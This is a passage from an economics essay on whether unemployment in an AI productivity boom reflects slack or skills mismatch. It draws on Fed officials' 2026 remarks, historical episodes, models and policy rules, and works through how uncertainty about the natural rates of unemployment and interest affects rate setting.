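Comparisons between occupations are harder to misread than any national total. If unemployment rose among analysts and coders while pay and vacancies rose quickly for nurses and electricians, weak spending would be a poor explanation, because it would hold down demand for all these workers. Slack would be a better explanation if pay slowed for nurses and electricians too.

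### How uncertain estimates of u* are

Officials could avoid these difficulties if they knew u*, but estimates of it are much too imprecise. In *How Precise Are Estimates of the Natural Rate of Unemployment?* (1997), the economists Douglas Staiger, James Stock and Mark Watson found that standard methods gave a typical 95 percent confidence interval of 5.1 to 7.7 percent for the natural rate in 1990. The interval was about as wide whether they treated the rate as constant or let it change over time, and using other measures of inflation and unemployment didn't narrow it much.

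The reason is that economists infer u* from inflation, which responds weakly to unemployment and strongly to other things. The usual relationship is:

change in inflation = −b × (u − u*) + other influences

Suppose *b* is 0.5. With unemployment at 5.3 percent in the example economy, inflation should fall by half a point over a year if u* is still 4.3 percent, and stay the same if u* has risen to 5.3 percent. A new tariff or a rise in the oil price could easily hide that half-point difference.

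Official estimates are close together, which can make them seem more certain than they are. FOMC members publish the unemployment rate they expect in the long run. Their median in June 2026 was 4.2 percent (Yardeni, *FOMC SEP Monitor*). The midpoint of their range was 4.15 percent, up from 4.0 a year earlier (St. Louis Fed, FRED, *Longer Run FOMC Summary of Economic Projections for the Civilian Unemployment Rate*). The Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2026) also uses 4.2 percent. But an interval as wide as the one for 1990, centered on 4.2, would run from 2.9 to 5.5 percent and include both accounts of the worked economy.

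The official estimates also move too slowly to capture a sudden effect of AI. FRED's *Noncyclical Rate of Unemployment* shows the budget office's projected natural rate falling by about 0.02 points over the year to late 2036, to 4.16 percent. Anyone who measures slack against such a smooth series will count almost any quick rise in unemployment as slack, whatever caused it. That would usually be right, since the natural rate has tended to move less than unemployment, but it would be wrong in Cook's scenario.

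### The 1970s

The best-known mistake about slack was overestimating it in the early 1970s, when American officials commonly treated 4 percent unemployment as full employment. Later estimates put the natural rate for that decade at around 6 percent. The young workforce that Kugler described was part of the reason, and officials also took years to recognize that productivity growth had slowed.

Athanasios Orphanides, an economist who worked at the Federal Reserve Board, examined the figures available at the time. In *The Quest for Prosperity without Inflation* (2003), he showed that policymakers had greatly overestimated potential output. Official estimates in 1975 put output more than 10 percent below potential, and later estimates put the shortfall at around half that. The Fed's policy looks far too loose in hindsight, but it looked much more reasonable to policymakers who believed the economy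 had so much room to grow.

An error of that size can build up gradually. If officials think potential output is growing by 4 percent a year and the true figure is 3, their estimate of its level will be about 5 percent too high after five years. By Okun's law, they would mistake more than two percentage points of unemployment for slack.

In an AI boom, officials could repeat the 1970s error about u*, but they would make the opposite error about productivity. In the 1970s, they overestimated potential output because productivity was growing more slowly than they thought. In an AI boom, productivity growth would be faster than they thought, so they would underestimate potential output. In the worked example, an official who still believed that potential output was growing by 2 percent would see output growing by 3 percent and conclude that the economy was overheating. If u* had not changed,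 output would actually be 1 percent below potential. The 1970s are therefore a reason to doubt estimates of slack in general, but only partly a reason to think that they are too high.

### The years after 2009

Many economists and officials made the opposite mistake after the financial crisis. Unemployment reached 10 percent in October 2009, and they thought much of it was structural. Construction had collapsed, and builders could not easily become nurses or machinists. Homeowners who owed more than their houses were worth had trouble moving to find work.

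The Beveridge curve seemed to confirm this. In August 2010, Narayana Kocherlakota, then president of the Minneapolis Fed, pointed out that job openings had risen by about a fifth in a year while unemployment had stayed near 9.5 percent. He concluded that most of the unemployment was due to mismatch, and said the Fed could not turn construction workers into manufacturing workers. His argument is very close to Cook's, except that it concerns a housing collapse instead of AI.

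Official estimates of the natural rate went up too. The midpoint of the range among FOMC members rose from 5.0 percent in February 2009 to 5.65 in May 2010, according to FRED. But a single high estimate can raise that midpoint, and the midpoint without the highest and lowest estimates rose much less, from 4.9 to 5.1 percent by FRED's figures for November 2009. The Congressional Budget Office added temporary structural factors to its short-term natural rate from 2008 onward, according to the notes DatasetIQ reproduces. These adjustments were small compared with the unemployment rate, which was 9.6 percent in May 2010. Even a natural rate of 5.65 percent left about four points of slack, so the committee as a whole never accepted that most of the problem was structural.

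Later research supported the committee. In *Mismatch Unemployment* (2014), Ayşegül Şahin and colleagues compared where the unemployed were looking for work with where the vacancies were. They found that mismatch across industries and occupations explained at most a third of the rise in unemployment, and mismatch across regions explained almost none. The outward shift of the curve was also less unusual than it seemed, because firms typically start advertising jobs early in a recovery, before unemployment falls. For a year or more, unemployment can therefore look too high given the vacancy rate.

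Kocherlakota changed his mind and by 2012 was arguing for low interest rates. Unemployment fell to 5 percent by the end of 2015 and to 3.5 percent in late 2019, while inflation spent most of the decade below 2 percent. Many of the workers whom economists had called structurally unemployable found jobs once employers had enough customers. Economists in 2010 had a strong reason to suspect slack from the start because spending had collapsed, whereas in Cook's AI boom output would be growing well. But the evidence for mismatch in 2010 was at least as good as any we have about AI now, and it still misled experienced people.

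## Testing whether rate cuts would mainly raise inflation

Cook's argument implies that, unlike in the recovery of the 2010s, more spending during an AI boom might leave displaced workers without jobs, or put them to work only by raising inflation. Whether she is right depends on which workers employers would hire to meet the extra demand, and on whether spending is already keeping up with what the economy can produce.

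### Following a rate cut through the economy

At the end of the year in the worked example, 952 people have jobs and 53 are unemployed. Suppose the Fed then cuts interest rates enough to raise spending by 1 percent.

If the displaced workers can do the jobs on offer, firms with 1 percent more orders hire about ten of them. With plenty of qualified applicants, employers can fill the jobs without raising pay, so they have little reason to raise prices. Unemployment falls to about 4.3 percent and inflation hardly moves. By Okun's law, the Fed would in practice need about twice as much extra spending to reduce unemployment by that amount.

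Now suppose the displaced workers can't do those jobs, and 40 cents of each extra dollar goes to businesses that can serve more customers with the AI they already use. These businesses sell more at the same prices without hiring. The other 60 cents goes to hospitals, building contractors and other employers that were already short of staff. They can't produce more, so they bid against one another for nurses and electricians who already have jobs, and charge their customers more. Output rises by 0.4 percent and prices by 0.6 percent, while unemployment stays close to 5.3 percent.

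If the Fed kept cutting rates and spending rose enough, a hospital might pay for a former coder's nursing course, and unemployment would fall. But inflation would climb for as long as unemployment stayed below u*, which is the trade-off Cook described. If each point of unemployment below u* adds half a point to inflation every year, holding unemployment one point below u* would raise inflation from 2 to 3.5 percent in three years.

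The trade-off may be milder than that. In *The Slope of the Phillips Curve* (2022), Jonathon Hazell and colleagues used data for American states and found that unemployment has only a weak effect on inflation while inflation expectations hold steady. Lower unemployment would then add less to inflation each year, provided people still trusted the Fed to bring inflation back to 2 percent. That assumption is less safe after five years of above-target inflation.

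The amount of inflation also depends on the 60–40 split in the example. If 90 cents of each dollar went to businesses that could expand with AI alone, output would rise by 0.9 percent and prices by only 0.1 percent, but nobody would gain a job. Cook linked the failure of rate cuts with inflation, but rate cuts could fail to create jobs without raising prices much. This is more likely with software, which costs little to copy, than it was with earlier machines, although chips and electricity limit how far AI services can expand.

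### When capacity grows faster than spending

A serious theoretical objection to Cook's claim is that better technology can itself create slack. Suppose dollar spending in the worked example grows 5 percent in a year. If businesses raise prices by their usual 2 percent, people buy about 3 percent more output. But if u* has not changed, the economy can produce 4 percent more, so some people are left without work.

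Because AI has cut firms' costs, they could afford to limit price increases to 1 percent, and the same 5 percent growth in spending would then buy everything the economy can produce. But firms are slow to change prices, so for a time spending lags behind capacity. The Fed could close the gap sooner by cutting rates until spending grew by 6 percent, and inflation would still be 2 percent. In this example, the unemployment is slack even though technology set it off, and a rate cut is the right response.

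The economist Jordi Galí developed this idea in *Technology, Employment, and the Business Cycle* (1999) and tested it on postwar American data. Labor productivity, or output per hour, changes for many reasons, so he isolated the effect of technology by assuming that only technology can change productivity permanently. He found that hours worked fell after technology improved, both in the United States and in most of the other large rich economies.

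In *Are Technology Improvements Contractionary?* (2006), Susanto Basu, John Fernald and Miles Kimball built a measure of technology from industry data, removing the effect of running people and machines harder. When technology improved, hours and business investment fell sharply at first and output changed little. Over the next few years, hours returned to normal and output rose strongly. We would expect this pattern if spending takes time to catch up with capacity.

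Lawrence Christiano, Martin Eichenbaum and Robert Vigfusson disputed Galí's finding in 2003, showing that it depends on how the statistician treats hours. Galí used changes in hours. When they used the level of hours per person instead, they found that hours rose after technology improved. They later got a similar result with an early version of the series that Basu, Fernald and Kimball built. Economists have good arguments for each treatment, so the data don't settle whether hours usually fall.

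Even a fall in hours worked does not necessarily indicate slack. Neville Francis and Valerie Ramey showed in 2005 that hours can fall after technology improves in a model where prices adjust freely, if people change their consumption gradually and investment is costly to adjust. But in that model, as in Williams's simulation, people work less by choice, so the model fits Cook's scenario poorly.

A better reply for Cook is that prices that adjust slowly can't hold employment down for long. Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson found in 2008 that a typical consumer price lasted about 8 to 11 months, excluding sales. Wages change more slowly, but if AI improved once and then stopped, most of the gap between spending and capacity should close within a few years. However, AI improves every year. If costs keep falling by more than firms expected, prices could lag behind costs each time, and the slack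 could last for as long as that continues.

The Fed's policy also affects how much slack appears. Galí, David López-Salido and Javier Vallés concluded in 2003 that the Fed's response to technology improvements since the early 1980s had been close to the best policy in a standard sticky-price model. This fits the view that interest rates can prevent most slack of this kind. But these studies measure hours across the whole economy, so they can't show whether people whose skills AI has replaced could fill the jobs that more spending would create.

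### When spending runs ahead of productivity

Galí's mechanism assumes that spending responds slowly. But people who expect to be richer may start spending before the gains arrive. Austan Goolsbee, the president of the Chicago Fed, made this argument on 8 May 2026 at the annual monetary policy conference of the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford University. The Chicago Fed's *The AI Revolution and Monetary Policy* (2026) explains the speech and the simulations behind it.

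Goolsbee (2025) was more optimistic about productivity. In that February 2025 speech, he called faster productivity growth "the positive supply-shock of our dreams" because it lets the economy grow and wages rise without setting off inflation, though he already saw possible short-run trade-offs. By May 2026 he was distinguishing between unexpected and expected productivity gains.

The simulations use a small model with one kind of worker, no capital, and wages and prices that are slow to change. Productivity grows 1 percentage point a year faster than usual for ten years. The central bank follows a rule that raises its interest rate when inflation, the output gap or the neutral rate rises.

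If the extra growth surprises people every year, they don't spend more in anticipation of it, and the neutral rate doesn't change. Firms' costs fall because wages lag behind productivity, so inflation falls and firms produce more. The rule then calls for an interest rate about 0.75 percentage points lower for as long as the surge lasts.

If everyone foresees the whole ten years, inflation falls by about as much, but households try to spend some of their future income now, before the economy has the capacity to meet that demand. The neutral rate rises, and the central bank has to set its rate about 0.5 points higher. If it ignores the change in the neutral rate and waits for inflation to appear, the economy overheats much more, and the bank ends up raising rates further than if it had acted early.

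Goolsbee compared the two cases to the two halves of the 1990s, which Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026) presents as a choice between 1995 and 1999. In 1995, few people recognized the productivity boom, and Greenspan could hold rates down. By 1999, the boom was widely known and share prices reflected it. The Fed raised rates six times in less than a year in 1999–2000. The current boom looks more like 1999 in this respect, since people were talking about AI's gains well before economists could find them in the data.

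Expected gains from AI raise spending today mainly through share prices. Kitco (2026), reporting on remarks that Goolsbee prepared for another conference that week, adds that record share prices were helping to sustain spending by affluent households. If, for example, hopes for AI added $5 trillion to the value of Americans' shares, and people spent 3 cents more a year for each extra dollar of wealth, their annual spending would rise by $150 billion, or roughly half a percent of GDP. An increase of that size would matter to the Fed but would not overheat the economy on its own.

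Waller, who shared the panel with Goolsbee at the Hoover conference, doubted that such effects were large. He suggested that people are slow to change their spending habits and that many can't borrow against future income. The Chicago economists added both features to the model, with about a third of households spending all they earn, and the main result held. It held even when 99 percent of households spent all they earned, because the few who could save still determined the interest rate. This reflects the simplicity of the model as much as the robustness of the argument.

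Williams also found that, in the New York Fed's larger model, inflation stays lower for a sustained period if people recognize faster productivity growth only gradually, but falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point if they recognize it at once. Real interest rates rise earlier if companies must buy new equipment to get the productivity gains, as they must with AI, because the purchases add to demand. Cook similarly said in Washington that spending on data centers and chips might already have pushed the neutral rate above its pre-pandemic level, and that the effect could reverse as the gains arrived.

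Goolsbee's argument supports Cook on inflation but not on unemployment. The output gap is positive in both of his scenarios, which means employers want more labor than the economy can sustain, so unemployment should fall. Unemployment can rise alongside heavy spending only if the people out of work can't do the jobs that the spending creates. The Chicago model can't represent this mismatch because all its workers are interchangeable.

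Other causes of inflation make early spending more dangerous. Later in May, Goolsbee told a Bank of Japan conference that an oil shock or disrupted supply chains would make the problem worse, according to a Reuters story carried by KELO. Hoffman and Goswami (2026) reported in *AI is an inflation problem, Fed’s Goolsbee says* that by October he was warning that AI-driven price rises were spilling over into unrelated parts of the economy.

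### Warsh's case for lower rates

Before Kevin Warsh became Fed chairman in May 2026, he took nearly the opposite view. In a late 2025 *Wall Street Journal* op-ed, quoted by the Mercatus Center, he predicted that AI would be "a significant disinflationary force" and wrote that the Fed should discard its inflation forecast for the next couple of years.

The reasoning starts from what labor costs per unit of output:

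growth in unit labor cost ≈ growth in pay − growth in productivity

If pay rises by 4 percent and productivity by 2 percent, the labor cost of each product rises by 2 percent. If productivity grows by 3.5 percent instead, that cost rises by only 0.5 percent. Firms can then hold prices down without losing money, which would give the Fed more room to cut rates.

At his confirmation hearing in April, Warsh said that AI's boost to supply might be "considerably bigger" than its effect on demand, according to Semafor's *Senators question Warsh's case for rate cuts* (2026). He was arguing about inflation and interest rates in general, not replying to Cook. But if he is right about supply and demand, much of any rise in unemployment would be the kind of slack Galí described, which rate cuts would reduce.

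However, his forecast of lower inflation applies only for a limited time. "Productivity gains are the predecessor to wage gains," he said in a December 2025 interview quoted by GlobeSt (2026). Once pay growth has risen by as much as productivity growth, unit labor costs rise at their old pace again and the downward pressure on inflation ends. Inflation would stay lower only if pay growth never fully caught up or productivity growth kept rising.

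Warsh's main precedent, Greenspan's decision in the 1990s, also does not fully support his case for rate cuts. Michael Pearce, an economist quoted in Market Realist's *Trump's Fed chair pick says AI can help reduce interest rates*, said that recognizing the boom helped the Fed hold off on raising rates but did not justify cutting them to a stimulative level. The Fed's rate was then about 5 percent and inflation was between 2 and 3 percent, so the real rate was at least 2 percent, compared with below 1 percent in late January 2026.

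Faster growth may also raise the neutral rate. Roubini (2026), an economist at New York University, argued that AI could reduce inflation only by raising growth, and that higher growth calls for a higher real interest rate. If the neutral real rate is 1 percent and inflation is 3 percent, the neutral policy rate is 4 percent. If AI then raises the neutral real rate to 2 percent and lowers inflation to 2 percent, the neutral policy rate is still 4 percent. The Fed would have no reason to cut, even if Warsh was right that AI would lower inflation.

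Most Fed officials who spoke on the subject were wary of acting on the forecast. Charles Schwab's *Fed Watch* quotes Barr as saying in February that the AI boom was unlikely to be a reason for lower policy rates. In a May 2026 speech on whether hopes for faster productivity growth should affect interest rates now, St. Louis Fed president Alberto Musalem called himself an optimist about AI. He found the evidence for lasting faster growth inconclusive, but he could already see the demand for electricity, memory chips and data centers. According to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026), he thought the risks of misjudging AI's effect on productivity and inflation were too great. Employ America, a research group that usually favors policies to keep employment high, reports that no one else on the committee expected AI to lower inflation soon.

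Outside the Fed, Kedia (2026), in *Kevin Warsh Is Right About Fed Reform*, warned that treating lower inflation as guaranteed could lead to premature rate cuts. Warsh himself was more cautious by August. In his speech *In Our Time* (2026), at the Fed's Jackson Hole conference, he listed as open questions whether AI would cause a lasting rise in productivity and whether it would complement labor or compete with it, and Cook's claim depends largely on the second.

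### Lost pay and long unemployment

People who lose their jobs also spend less, which creates slack even if the job losses began as a structural problem. A rough calculation suggests this effect is small. If AI displaced 1.7 million workers, or 1 percent of the labor force, who each earned $70,000, they would lose $119 billion a year in total. If they cut their spending by 60 cents for each dollar lost, they would spend about $71 billion less. If the same $119 billion went to company owners who spent an extra 10 cents of each dollar, the owners would spend about $12 billion more. Total spending would fall by about $60 billion, or 0.2 percent of GDP, which by Okun's law would add about a tenth of a percentage point to unemployment.

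Fear could do more damage, because if the households that kept their jobs cut their spending by 1 percent, the loss would be close to 0.7 percent of GDP. Unemployment that begins with a mismatch of skills could therefore spread to waiters and shop assistants, whom rate cuts could help. But companies may put their higher profits into data centers, as many are doing now, and then total spending may not fall at all. The risk of weak demand is greater once that construction slows.

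The damage from long unemployment gives the Fed another reason to respond. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Steven Davis and Till von Wachter found that men who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs went on to lose the equivalent of 1.4 years of earnings over the following decades if national unemployment was below 6 percent when they were laid off. The loss was 2.8 years if unemployment was above 8 percent. Danny Yagan found in 2019 that American areas hit harder by the recession of 2007–09 still had lower employment in 2015, even after their unemployment rates had recovered. If the Fed mistakes slack for structural unemployment and does nothing, some of that slack may become structural.

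High spending may not undo the damage from long unemployment. In a 2013 study, Kory Kroft, Fabian Lange and Matthew Notowidigdo sent fictitious résumés to about 3,000 job postings. Employers were less likely to call applicants who had been out of work for longer, and the drop was steeper in cities with strong job markets. When jobs are plentiful, an employer may assume that someone still without one is a poor worker. A displaced coder could face that suspicion in an AI boom, when most other people are doing well. Rate cuts are therefore more useful for preventing long unemployment than for ending it.

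### Models in which firms can automate

*Monetary Policy in the Age of Automation* (2021), by Luca Fornaro and Martin Wolf, examines monetary policy when firms can choose between workers and machines. Lower interest rates make machines cheaper to finance, so a rate cut can lead firms to invest and automate more. In that case, output rises with little effect on employment or inflation, and the cut helps businesses that can expand without hiring.

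But Fornaro and Wolf also found that technology that lets firms automate more tasks can cause persistent unemployment unless expansionary policy accompanies it. Both results can be true because the effect of more spending depends on whether firms respond by buying machines or hiring people. At first they may mostly buy machines, but they have to hire once further automation is no longer worthwhile. The Fed might therefore need to cut rates by a lot, or for a long time, before displaced workers benefited.

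*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Output and Inflation* (2024), by Iñaki Aldasoro and three other economists at the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, models AI as a permanent rise in productivity that varies by industry. If households and firms don't foresee the gains, inflation falls at first, and rising demand pushes it up later. If they do foresee the gains, inflation rises at once. In the Chicago simulations, inflation falls even when people expect the boom. The central bank's behavior probably explains part of the difference, because inflation also rises in the Chicago model when the central bank waits instead of raising its rate early.

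These models help show whether spending will lead or lag capacity, but they provide little evidence about mismatch because workers are interchangeable in both Fornaro and Wolf's model and the Chicago one. To test Cook's claim directly, a model would need separate occupations, slow or costly retraining, and a central bank that sets its rate while AI displaces workers in only some of those occupations.

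### When the claim holds

Cook's claim is correct under one combination of conditions and wrong or incomplete under the others. The table shows what a rate cut would do in each case.

| | Spending lags behind capacity | Spending keeps up or runs ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Displaced workers can fill the new jobs** | Unemployment falls with little inflation | Unemployment is already falling, and a cut would overheat the economy |
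| **They cannot fill them** | Firms sell more but hire few people, and inflation stays low | Unemployment barely falls and inflation rises, as Cook argued |

The effect of a rate cut could change during a single boom. If AI improves faster than people expect, spending may at first lag behind capacity, and a cut would help. If investors and consumers then grow confident, spending could overtake capacity before displaced workers have retrained, and a cut would mainly raise inflation, as Cook claims. Her claim would weaken as those workers retrained or if AI investment fell.

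If only part of a rise in unemployment is slack, the Fed can reverse that part by cutting rates without raising inflation much. Cook's claim that rate cuts would mainly raise inflation applies to the rest.

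## Setting the interest rate when the natural rate is uncertain

An official who can't tell whether new unemployment is slack still has to choose an interest rate, and a simple formula shows how much depends on that judgment. The Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), which went to Congress in July, lists several policy rules, formulas that turn a few economic figures into a suggested rate. The balanced-approach rule is:

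rate = r* + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 2 × (u* − u)

The first two terms add up to the neutral rate before adjusting for inflation. The rule sets the interest rate above that level when inflation exceeds 2 percent, and below it when unemployment, *u*, exceeds the natural rate.

Suppose r* is 1 percent, inflation is 3 percent, and unemployment has risen to 5.3 percent, as in the worked example. If u* is still 4.3 percent, the rule gives 1 + 3 + 0.5 − 2, or 2.5 percent. If u* has also risen to 5.3 percent, the last term is zero and the rule gives 4.5 percent, the same rate as before unemployment rose. If half of the new unemployment is slack, the rule gives 3.5 percent. The judgment about slack can therefore change the suggested rate by up to two percentage points, or eight of the Fed's usual quarter-point steps.

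The statistical uncertainty about u* is larger than that. An interval of 2.9 to 5.5 percent, as wide as the one Staiger, Stock and Watson found, corresponds to interest rates from −0.3 to 4.9 percent.

The FOMC regularly consults such rules but does not follow any mechanically. The rules use only a few variables, and most need estimates of u* and r*. They also give different rates. John Taylor's original 1993 rule, in the version the Fed uses, puts half as much weight on unemployment, so it gives 3.5 or 4.5 percent in the example. In July 2026, the *Monetary Rules Report* (2026) calculated rates from 3.76 to 6.01 percent using four rules, when the Fed's actual range was 3.5 to 3.75 percent.

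### AI and the neutral rate

The neutral rate, r*, is also unknown. If it is 1.5 percent instead of 1 percent, both results in the example rise by half a percentage point, to 3.0 and 5.0 percent.

Cook thought AI investment might have raised r* for now, and that productivity gains or greater inequality could later lower it. Barr expects productivity gains to keep r* high, because businesses would continue investing and households expecting higher wages would save less. He raised his long-run estimate modestly in 2025 because of higher productivity.

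Cook and Barr could both be right, at different times. In standard models, r* depends on how fast people expect their incomes to grow. In the simplest version, a lasting one-percentage-point rise in growth raises r* by about one point. Barr's prediction fits the years when AI is speeding up growth. Cook's fits the later period, when growth returns to normal and r* falls back, even though people are richer than before.

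Evidence that AI has already raised r* is mixed. The five largest investors in AI data centers spent $200 billion on capital projects in 2024 and may spend nearly $1 trillion a year by 2027, compared with total private investment of about $5.5 trillion, according to *How is AI influencing interest rates* (Horwich 2026). Yet private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, because housing's share has shrunk. AI could still have raised r*. Interest rates are higher than in 2018, which would normally reduce investment, so the flat share suggests that companies' demand for funds has grown.

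Bond prices offer less evidence that AI has raised r*. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*, note that many estimates of r* have risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020. They used four models to estimate r* daily from Treasury bond prices, then added up the changes over the three days around each major AI release. The estimates should have risen on those days if investors expected AI to raise r*, but they fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government deficits explained only about a fifth of the rise since 2020. Investors also learn about AI at other times, such as when a company announces a new data center, so the study may miss part of AI's effect.

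Current estimates of r* differ by more than 2 points. The St. Louis Fed's *Comparing the FOMC's Estimate of R-Star with Alternative Estimates* (2026) averaged six estimates for the end of 2025. The lowest came from a model that Williams developed with two colleagues. The highest came from inflation-protected Treasury bonds, whose yields include compensation for risk and so may overstate r*. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog, used a model of several countries and got a lower figure for 2024. Cúrdia (2026), in *Assessing a Medium-Run Natural Rate of Interest*, estimated the rate over roughly the next five years. The table shows what each estimate would mean in the worked economy.

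| Estimate | r* | Rule's rate if the new unemployment is slack | Rule's rate if it is structural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty Street Economics, 2024 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Williams's model, late 2025 | just under 1% | about 2.5% | about 4.5% |
| FOMC median, June 2026 | 1.1% | 2.6% | 4.6% |
| St. Louis Fed average, late 2025 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 4.9% |
| Cúrdia, August 2026 | 1.5% | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| Inflation-protected bonds, late 2025 | just over 3% | about 4.5% | about 6.5% |

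A rate of 4.5 percent could therefore be right if there is no slack and r* is low, or if there is one percentage point of slack and r* is high.

Even when officials agree on r*, they can disagree about whether policy is loose. In August, Cúrdia judged the Fed's 3.5 to 3.75 percent range somewhat stimulative. But the same range is about half a point above policymakers' own long-run estimate of the neutral rate, 3.1 percent (Kitco, *One neutral rate estimate suggests Fed's policy stance is accommodative, paper says*, 2026). The difference comes mainly from expected inflation. The 3.1 percent estimate assumes inflation of 2 percent. If people expect 3 percent instead, the neutral rate is 4.1 percent, which is above the Fed's range.

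The balanced-approach rule can also be applied to actual data from September 2026, when unemployment was 4.1 percent and core PCE inflation, which leaves out food and energy, was about 3.2 percent. With the FOMC's median estimates of 4.2 percent for u* and 1.1 percent for r*, the rule gives a rate of 5.1 percent. The Fed set a range of 3.75 to 4 percent, which the rule would match only if u* were about 3.6 percent. But officials had reasons to react less strongly than the rule prescribes. According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026), its staff attributed the rise in inflation over the year mostly to tariffs, energy and other input costs, and technology goods that the AI buildout had made more expensive.

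### What each mistake would cost

If the Fed cuts to 2.5 percent and the unemployment is structural, the rate is two points too low. Prices rise faster, which most hurts people whose incomes don't keep up, such as workers with slow raises and retirees with fixed pensions. Homeowners with fixed-rate mortgages gain because they repay their loans in dollars that are worth less, but the displaced coders may gain very little.

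The Fed then has to bring inflation back down. Suppose the mistake adds 1.5 points to inflation, and each point of unemployment above u* lowers inflation by half a point a year. Reversing the mistake would take three years with unemployment one point above u*, which means about 1.7 million more people out of work during that time. Many of them would be from construction and manufacturing, which depend on borrowing, even though they did nothing to cause the original problem. Unemployment can rise further if people stop believing the Fed will meet its inflation target. It reached 10.8 percent in late 1982 as the Fed ended the inflation of the 1970s.

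If the Fed instead holds the rate at 4.5 percent and the unemployment comes from weak demand, about 1.7 million people who could be working are idle, and the country loses roughly $300 billion of output a year. Stephanie Aaronson, Mary Daly and colleagues found in *Okun Revisited* (2019) that unemployment among Black, Hispanic and less-educated workers rises most in a weak economy. An AI slump might start with graduates, but it would probably reach these groups if spending stayed weak. Some people would also earn less for decades, as Davis and von Wachter found.

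The losses from unemployment fall on far fewer people than the losses from inflation. If a household spends $60,000 a year and its income doesn't adjust, an extra percentage point of inflation costs it about $600. Someone who loses a $70,000 job for a year loses more than a hundred times as much, before unemployment benefits. But inflation affects nearly everyone, so weighing the two requires a judgment about fairness as well as economics.

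### Ways to act on uncertain estimates

The simplest response is to weight each possible rate by the probability that it is right. If officials thought slack and structural unemployment were equally likely, they would set the rate at 3.5 percent, halfway between 2.5 and 4.5 percent, and change it as evidence came in.

**Smaller steps.** William Brainard showed in *Uncertainty and the Effectiveness of Policy* (1967) that officials should usually do less if they are unsure how strongly their policy works. Suppose they want to lower unemployment by one point. On average, a one-point rate cut lowers it by half a point, so they would need a two-point cut. If the effect could easily be a quarter of a point larger or smaller, the best cut is:

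0.5 / (0.5² + 0.25²) = 1.6 points

Policymakers who choose a smaller interest rate cut accept that unemployment will probably stay a little too high, because a bigger cut would also magnify any error in their estimate of its effect. Uncertainty about that effect could be large in an AI boom, since nobody knows how many displaced workers extra spending would put back to work.

Neel Kashkari, the president of the Minneapolis Fed, also favors raising rates in small steps. According to *Weekly Update*, he would rather see modest increases now, which the Fed can slow or pause if inflation fades, than a larger correction later. But inflation could become entrenched before small steps raise rates enough to contain it.

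**Less weight on u*.** In *Robust Monetary Policy Rules with Unknown Natural Rates* (2002), Orphanides and Williams found that a central bank does much better if it allows for errors in its estimates of u* and r*. It should put less weight on the gap between unemployment and u*, and more on inflation and on changes in unemployment. The Fed's report includes a rule of this kind, the first-difference rule:

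rate = last quarter's rate + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) − change in unemployment over the past year

The rule needs neither u* nor r*. Suppose the interest rate starts at 4.5 percent, inflation stays at 3 percent and unemployment rises steadily from 4.3 to 5.3 percent over a year. The rule lowers the rate to 4.0 percent by the end of that year and to 3.75 percent soon afterwards. If unemployment then stays at 5.3 percent and inflation doesn't fall, the rate returns to 4.5 percent by the end of the second year. If inflation drops to 2.5 percent in the second year, as it might if there were slack, the rate ends that year at 3.5 percent.

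The rule gives displaced workers some help at first, after which the interest rate depends on inflation. But it could withdraw that help too early if tariffs or oil prices were raising inflation and masking the effect of slack. The Fed also notes that rules like this often make employment and inflation more volatile than rules that use u*.

Cúrdia simulated a policy that follows short-run estimates of r*, one that follows his steadier medium-run estimate and one that treats r* as constant. The constant-r* policy missed the Fed's goals by much more than the other two. The short-run policy did best if the Fed knew r* exactly. Once he allowed for measurement error, the medium-run policy kept unemployment closer to target by a little less than 0.1 points, with smaller swings in interest rates. These results support using a steady estimate of r*, but they provide little evidence about AI and mismatch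 because he infers unemployment from the output gap.

AI makes it more useful to have a policy that works under several assumptions. Lenzu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Monetary Policy*, argues that AI blurs the line between cyclical and structural change. He recommends looking directly at firms' costs instead of relying only on the usual relationship between inflation and slack.

Risk management also means considering how bad each mistake would be. Suppose the harm from an error rises with its square, so a two-point error is four times as bad as a one-point error. If officials think slack and structural unemployment are equally likely, and that setting the rate too low is twice as harmful as setting it too high by the same amount, the best rate is about 3.8 percent. If setting it too high is twice as harmful, the best rate is about 3.2 percent. Officials who agree about the data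 can therefore disagree about the best rate by more than half a point.

### Waiting for productivity, and acting early on jobs

Musalem argued for caution about inflation in his May 2026 speech. He said that if the Fed restrains spending now and the productivity gains arrive, it can lower rates later. But if the Fed counts on gains that don't arrive, inflation stays high and the public may lose confidence in the 2 percent target. Investors could then demand higher long-term interest rates, so keeping the policy rate too low might even discourage investment.

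Musalem's staff estimated a 25 percent chance that the United States was in a period of high productivity growth in early 2026. With Williams's averages of 3 percent for fast periods and 1.5 percent for slow ones, that implies expected productivity growth of about 1.9 percent. The estimate is about whether the boom has already begun, so it is less informative about whether AI will cause one later. Musalem also rejected the idea that lower rates would speed up AI investment enough to reduce inflation. For that to happen, the investment would have to respond strongly to interest rates and the technology would have to deliver the expected gains.

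Musalem's argument is persuasive on inflation, but it assumes a stable labor market, which the country had when he spoke. The argument is weaker if unemployment is rising, because restraining spending while capacity grows could create the slack that Galí described. A later rate cut would not make up for the months people had already spent without work.

Before Cook's speech, Waller argued in *The Case for Cutting Now* (2025) that the Fed should not wait for the job market to deteriorate before cutting rates, because rate changes take time to work. His argument is stronger for an AI transition that starts with slow hiring, since layoffs and benefit claims would give little warning. Two other facts support acting early: unemployment tends to keep rising once it has gone up by half a percentage point, and economists overestimated how much of it was structural after 2009.

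A small early cut also does fairly little harm if it turns out to be wrong. Under the same assumptions, a half-point cut lowers unemployment by a quarter of a point. If the unemployment was structural, a year at that lower rate adds about an eighth of a point to inflation. If it was slack, the cut puts roughly 430,000 people to work. The Fed could make such a cut when hiring fell across many occupations, and reverse it if vacancies and wage growth held up. The best objection is that inflation has been above target for more than five years, so even a small addition could damage people's trust more than the calculation assumes.

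### The August 2025 strategy statement

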